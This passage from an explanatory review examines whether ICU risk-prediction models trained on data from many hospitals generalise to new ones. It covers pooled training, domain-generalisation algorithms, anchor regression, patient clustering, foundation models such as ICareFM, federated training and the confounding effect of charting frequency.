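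Models trained on pooled data did not match locally trained ones. For sepsis in Boston, the pooled model scored 0.787, compared with 0.769 for the imported eICU model and 0.824 for the local model, so pooling closed about a third of the gap between them. For kidney injury in Bern, the pooled model scored 0.683, while a local one scored about 0.83.

Pooled models also often overestimated risk, even after the researchers recalibrated them on patients from the training hospitals. Differences in outcome rates may explain much of this, since kidney injury occurred in 19% of stays in the Amsterdam database but 37% in the other three databases combined.

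The journal version, *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets on the Generalizability of Machine Learning* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2024), adds a caveat to the conclusion that training on more hospitals will make models more robust. Good performance at a new hospital still depended on having compatible hospitals in the training data.

Training on many hospitals helps even less when the outcome depends on local arrangements. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* (2024) covers models, trained on a database from many institutions, that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. They did very well on independent patients from many institutions but much worse at one particular hospital. Models built at that hospital by the same method did very well. The researchers think this is probably because where a child goes next depends on free beds, nursing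 capacity and local protocols.

### Five algorithms for generalising

Ordinary pooled training minimises the average error over all patients, whichever hospital they come from. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five algorithms meant to favour patterns that hold at more than one hospital:

- CORAL, the correlation alignment penalty, here makes the internal representations of the training hospitals resemble each other, since there is no target hospital to align with.
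- VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises the model when its error differs between training hospitals.
- Fishr compares gradients, the corrections that each patient's error sends back through the network, and penalises differences between hospitals in how these corrections vary.
- MLDG (meta-learning domain generalisation) treats some training hospitals as pretend new ones, and favours updates that reduce the error on both the remaining hospitals and the pretend new ones.
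- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to whichever hospital currently has the largest error.

The table averages their AUROCs over the four held-out databases.

| Training method | Death | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.747 |
| CORAL | 0.816 | 0.777 | 0.744 |
| VREx | 0.814 | 0.740 | 0.691 |
| Fishr | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
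| MLDG | 0.821 | 0.773 | 0.737 |
| GroupDRO | 0.825 | 0.798 | 0.740 |

None of the five methods consistently beat ordinary pooling. GroupDRO came closest, with a statistically significant gain in two of 12 comparisons and no significant loss. VREx produced the largest single gain, raising the kidney injury score in Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the eICU score from 0.804 to 0.656. A hospital without outcome data could not know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

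VREx and GroupDRO both penalize a model for a larger error at one hospital, even when that hospital's patients are simply harder to rank, as eICU's are for sepsis. Forcing the errors to match can make predictions worse at the easier hospital, which is probably a problem here.

Three training databases may also be too few for an algorithm to identify which patterns hold across hospitals. Adding hospitals would help, but it would also improve ordinary pooling. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite two earlier studies that struggled to find a performance gap between groups of eICU hospitals, perhaps because with 208 hospitals nearly every test hospital has a close match in the training data.

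### Anchor regression

A more encouraging result comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They used nine databases with about 400,000 patients, drawing on the collection that Burger, Sergeev and colleagues described in *Towards Foundation Models* (2024). Their motivating example is drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs' effect on pressure should be much the same everywhere. Their association with death also depends on how sick a patient has to be before doctors prescribe them, which varies with local policy. Anchor regression penalises relationships that vary with a chosen variable, the anchor, which here is the database a patient comes from. It minimises

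Σ (error)² + (γ − 1) × Σ nₑ × (average error in database e)²,

where nₑ is the number of samples from database e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary training, and a larger γ puts more weight on being right on average in every database.

Suppose two databases are the same size. Model A's predictions are 0.2 too high on average in one and 0.2 too low in the other, and its errors scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Model B is right on average in both databases, but its errors have a standard deviation of 0.55, so its mean squared error is about 0.30. Ordinary training selects A because its error is lower. With γ = 2, the systematic part of the error counts double, so A's loss rises to 0.25 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.33 while B's stays the same, and training selects B. The hope is that a model with no systematic error in the training databases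 will have less of it in a new one.

Londschien's team also built a version from boosted trees and tested both on predicting kidney injury, circulatory failure, and future creatinine and lactate. They held out three unusual sources entirely: a group of hospitals around Chicago, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese database that covers only patients with suspected infection. For the other six, they trained on five at a time and tested on the sixth. Two of those six come from the same Boston hospital in different years, so when either is the test set, the training data already includes patients from that hospital.

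With the boosted trees, the penalty cut the squared error for creatinine by around 1% for four targets and 3% for the children's hospital. To judge whether such small gains matter, the researchers estimated how many local patients a purely local model would need to do as well. For several targets, the penalty roughly doubled that number.

These gains require a well-chosen γ, which is hard to find. When the researchers picked γ by holding out one training database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. The benefit in practice would therefore be smaller, and some targets gained nothing.

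The penalty gives only limited protection against unequal charting. The models' inputs include the highest and lowest readings in a window and the share of hours with a measurement, all of which change with charting frequency. If sparse charting makes a model overestimate risk for stable patients and underestimate it for deteriorating ones by the same total amount, the average error is zero and the penalty doesn't increase.

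Charting habits also affected the labels. Staff at the two Chinese sources recorded mean arterial pressure so rarely that the researchers counted an unmeasured pressure as normal. Otherwise, nearly every label for circulatory failure would have been positive.

### How many local patients outside data can replace

Londschien and colleagues divide a hospital's choice into three stages, based on how many local patients it has data on. With very few, it should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model on the local data, and with many, it should ignore the outside data and train its own model.

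Refitting a boosted model keeps the splits in each tree and changes only the values at the ends of the branches. If a branch originally added 0.30 to the score, fitting to local patients alone gives 0.20, and the hospital gives the old value a weight of 0.6, the new value is 0.26. Branches that no local patient reaches keep their old values.

For five of the six main databases, the outside data helped as much as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would have, and they stopped helping once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. The two Boston databases are among the five, which probably makes the outside data look more useful than they would otherwise. For the children's hospital, the outside data helped only as much as about 100 local patients would have when predicting lactate or creatinine.

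*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) also found that outside models and data helped only when local data were scarce. When models were moved between a European university hospital and Boston, logistic regression transferred more reliably than boosted trees or neural networks, which often overfitted to local patterns. This is a good reason for caution about complex models trained at a single hospital, but it is weaker evidence about complex models trained on hundreds.

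### Finding hidden groups of patients

Hospital names may be the wrong way to divide up the training data. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization*, let their method, SLDG, find its own groups:

1. An encoder gives each patient several representations, one for each type of event, such as diagnoses, treatments and medications.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar patients separately for each type, so one patient can belong to a heart failure group and a ventilation group at once.
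3. Each group gets its own classifier, and a patient's prediction is a weighted average of the classifiers, with the closest groups counting most.
4. Training updates the encoder and repeats the grouping, three times in all.

Wu and colleagues trained a model on eICU hospitals in three US regions and tested it on those in the Midwest, which they chose because it had shown the largest performance gap in a pilot study.

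| AUROC in the Midwest | Readmission within 15 days | Death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the other regions | 0.510 | 0.803 |
| Best rival method | 0.578 | 0.818 |
| SLDG | 0.623 | 0.824 |
| Trained on the Midwest | 0.677 | 0.839 |

The gain is large for readmission, where ordinary training was barely better than chance, and small for death. Readmission depends partly on each hospital's own criteria, which may be why predictions of it transferred so badly. The result depends on the details of the clustering. When the researchers replaced their automatic procedure with a standard one, the readmission score fell to 0.553.

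SLDG does not specifically adjust for charting frequency. It averages the representations of all of a patient's events of one type, so a laboratory test that staff repeat ten times would count ten times in that average.

### Models pre-trained on large collections

Developers can also pre-train a model on pooled, unlabelled records from many hospitals. When the data are broad and the model can serve many tasks, researchers call it a foundation model.

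Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025), in *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, trained a network to forecast the later part of an ICU stay from the earlier part. They pre-trained it on two of MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU, then fine-tuned it on the third to predict death, measuring performance by AUPRC. Only the eICU test uses hospitals absent from pre-training, since both MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital.

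| Local eICU stays | Pre-trained, whole network fine-tuned | Pre-trained, only the output layer fine-tuned | Same network from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.284 | 0.254 | 0.209 |
| 5,000 | 0.339 | 0.291 | 0.301 |
| 9,000 | 0.352 | 0.295 | 0.316 |

The pre-trained network did better with 5,000 local stays than the network without pre-training did with 9,000, so pre-training reduced the number of labelled stays needed by at least 4,000. The experiment is good evidence that pre-training helps. But all the pre-training data for this test came from one Boston hospital, so it provides no evidence that using a variety of hospitals helps. The researchers also compared the network only with other neural networks, and boosted trees might have been harder to beat.

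The network takes the time of each measurement as an input and handles missing values explicitly, which helps with irregular records. However, the forecasting error counts only values that staff recorded, so heavily charted patients have more influence on training. If visits from Mayo Clinic and Christiana Care were pooled, a typical Mayo visit, with 440 recorded events, could count about nine times as much as a Christiana visit with 50.

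The largest effort so far is ICareFM. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, trained it on 650,000 stays from the United States, Europe and China, with over a billion measurements. It learns to predict when events in a patient's record will happen, so training needs no outcome labels. They report that it beat conventional models and other recent foundation models, including at hospitals and on tasks not used in training.

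Londschien and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote that work, report that its model, without any local data, predicted about as well as one trained on several thousand local patients. They also report that quadrupling the outside data improved predictions about as much as doubling the local data. If that pattern continued, matching the benefit of ten times as many local patients would take 100 times as much outside data, or 65 million stays. Local records are therefore much more valuable than outside ones, although outside records may be easier for a small hospital to get.

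A later test at Robert Bosch Krankenhaus in Stuttgart suggests that outside data can keep helping at larger local sample sizes than the boosted-tree results imply. Londschien's boosted trees stopped gaining from outside data at 10,000 to 50,000 local patients. According to CAIM (2026), the medical AI centre in Vienna that hosted a talk on the work, an evaluation on seven prediction tasks found that a version of ICareFM adapted to the hospital in stages beat local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. The result doesn't show how well the model would work on a hospital's first day, before adaptation. It also isn't independent, since the speaker, Moritz Fuchs, is listed as an author on ICareFM's *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* page. The developers plan to release their harmonised data, which would let other groups check the result.

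For ordinary health records, the reduction in labelled data can be larger. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024) tested a model from Stanford at other hospitals. After further pre-training on local records, the model needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match a boosted-tree model trained on all of them. The hospital still has to supply its unlabelled records, so the reduction is mainly in the number of outcome labels it needs.

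Federated training may let hospitals train a model together without handing over patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients and shares only the resulting changes to it. Three US health systems trained a model this way on 122,251 intensive care hospitalisations, and it kept most of the performance of one trained on the combined records, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records*.

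None of these results isolates the effect of charting frequency. Pike's models still benefited from observation patterns when he trained them on many hospitals, which is some reason for optimism. A stronger test would thin out the records at an unseen hospital, as Pike did, and check whether ICareFM kept its advantage.

### Turning records into text

A model can use the names of events to avoid matching hospitals' codes and units by hand. SLDG runs each event's name through ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical notes, which turns the name into a list of numbers. Two codes for "heart rate" then start out with similar numbers, and the model can handle a code it has never seen as long as the code has a name. This depends on the names being good. When Nestor's team matched MIMIC codes by their written descriptions, the result was worse than grouping them by hand.

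A large language model can instead convert the whole record. It writes a short summary of a stretch of the patient's chart, and a second model turns that summary into a fixed-length list of numbers for an ordinary classifier. If one hospital records a creatinine of 97 micromoles per litre and another records 1.1 mg/dL, both summaries can describe it as near normal. The classifier's inputs also have the same shape even when hospitals have different time grids and missing values, so it needs no redesign.

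A summary can't include what nobody charted, so it would still miss a short dip in blood pressure between two readings. And if it mentions that staff measured lactate five times overnight, the classifier receives the hospital's testing habits in words instead of numbers. Telling the language model to leave out such remarks would remove the most obvious part of that signal, but would also lose whatever it correctly showed about the staff's concern.
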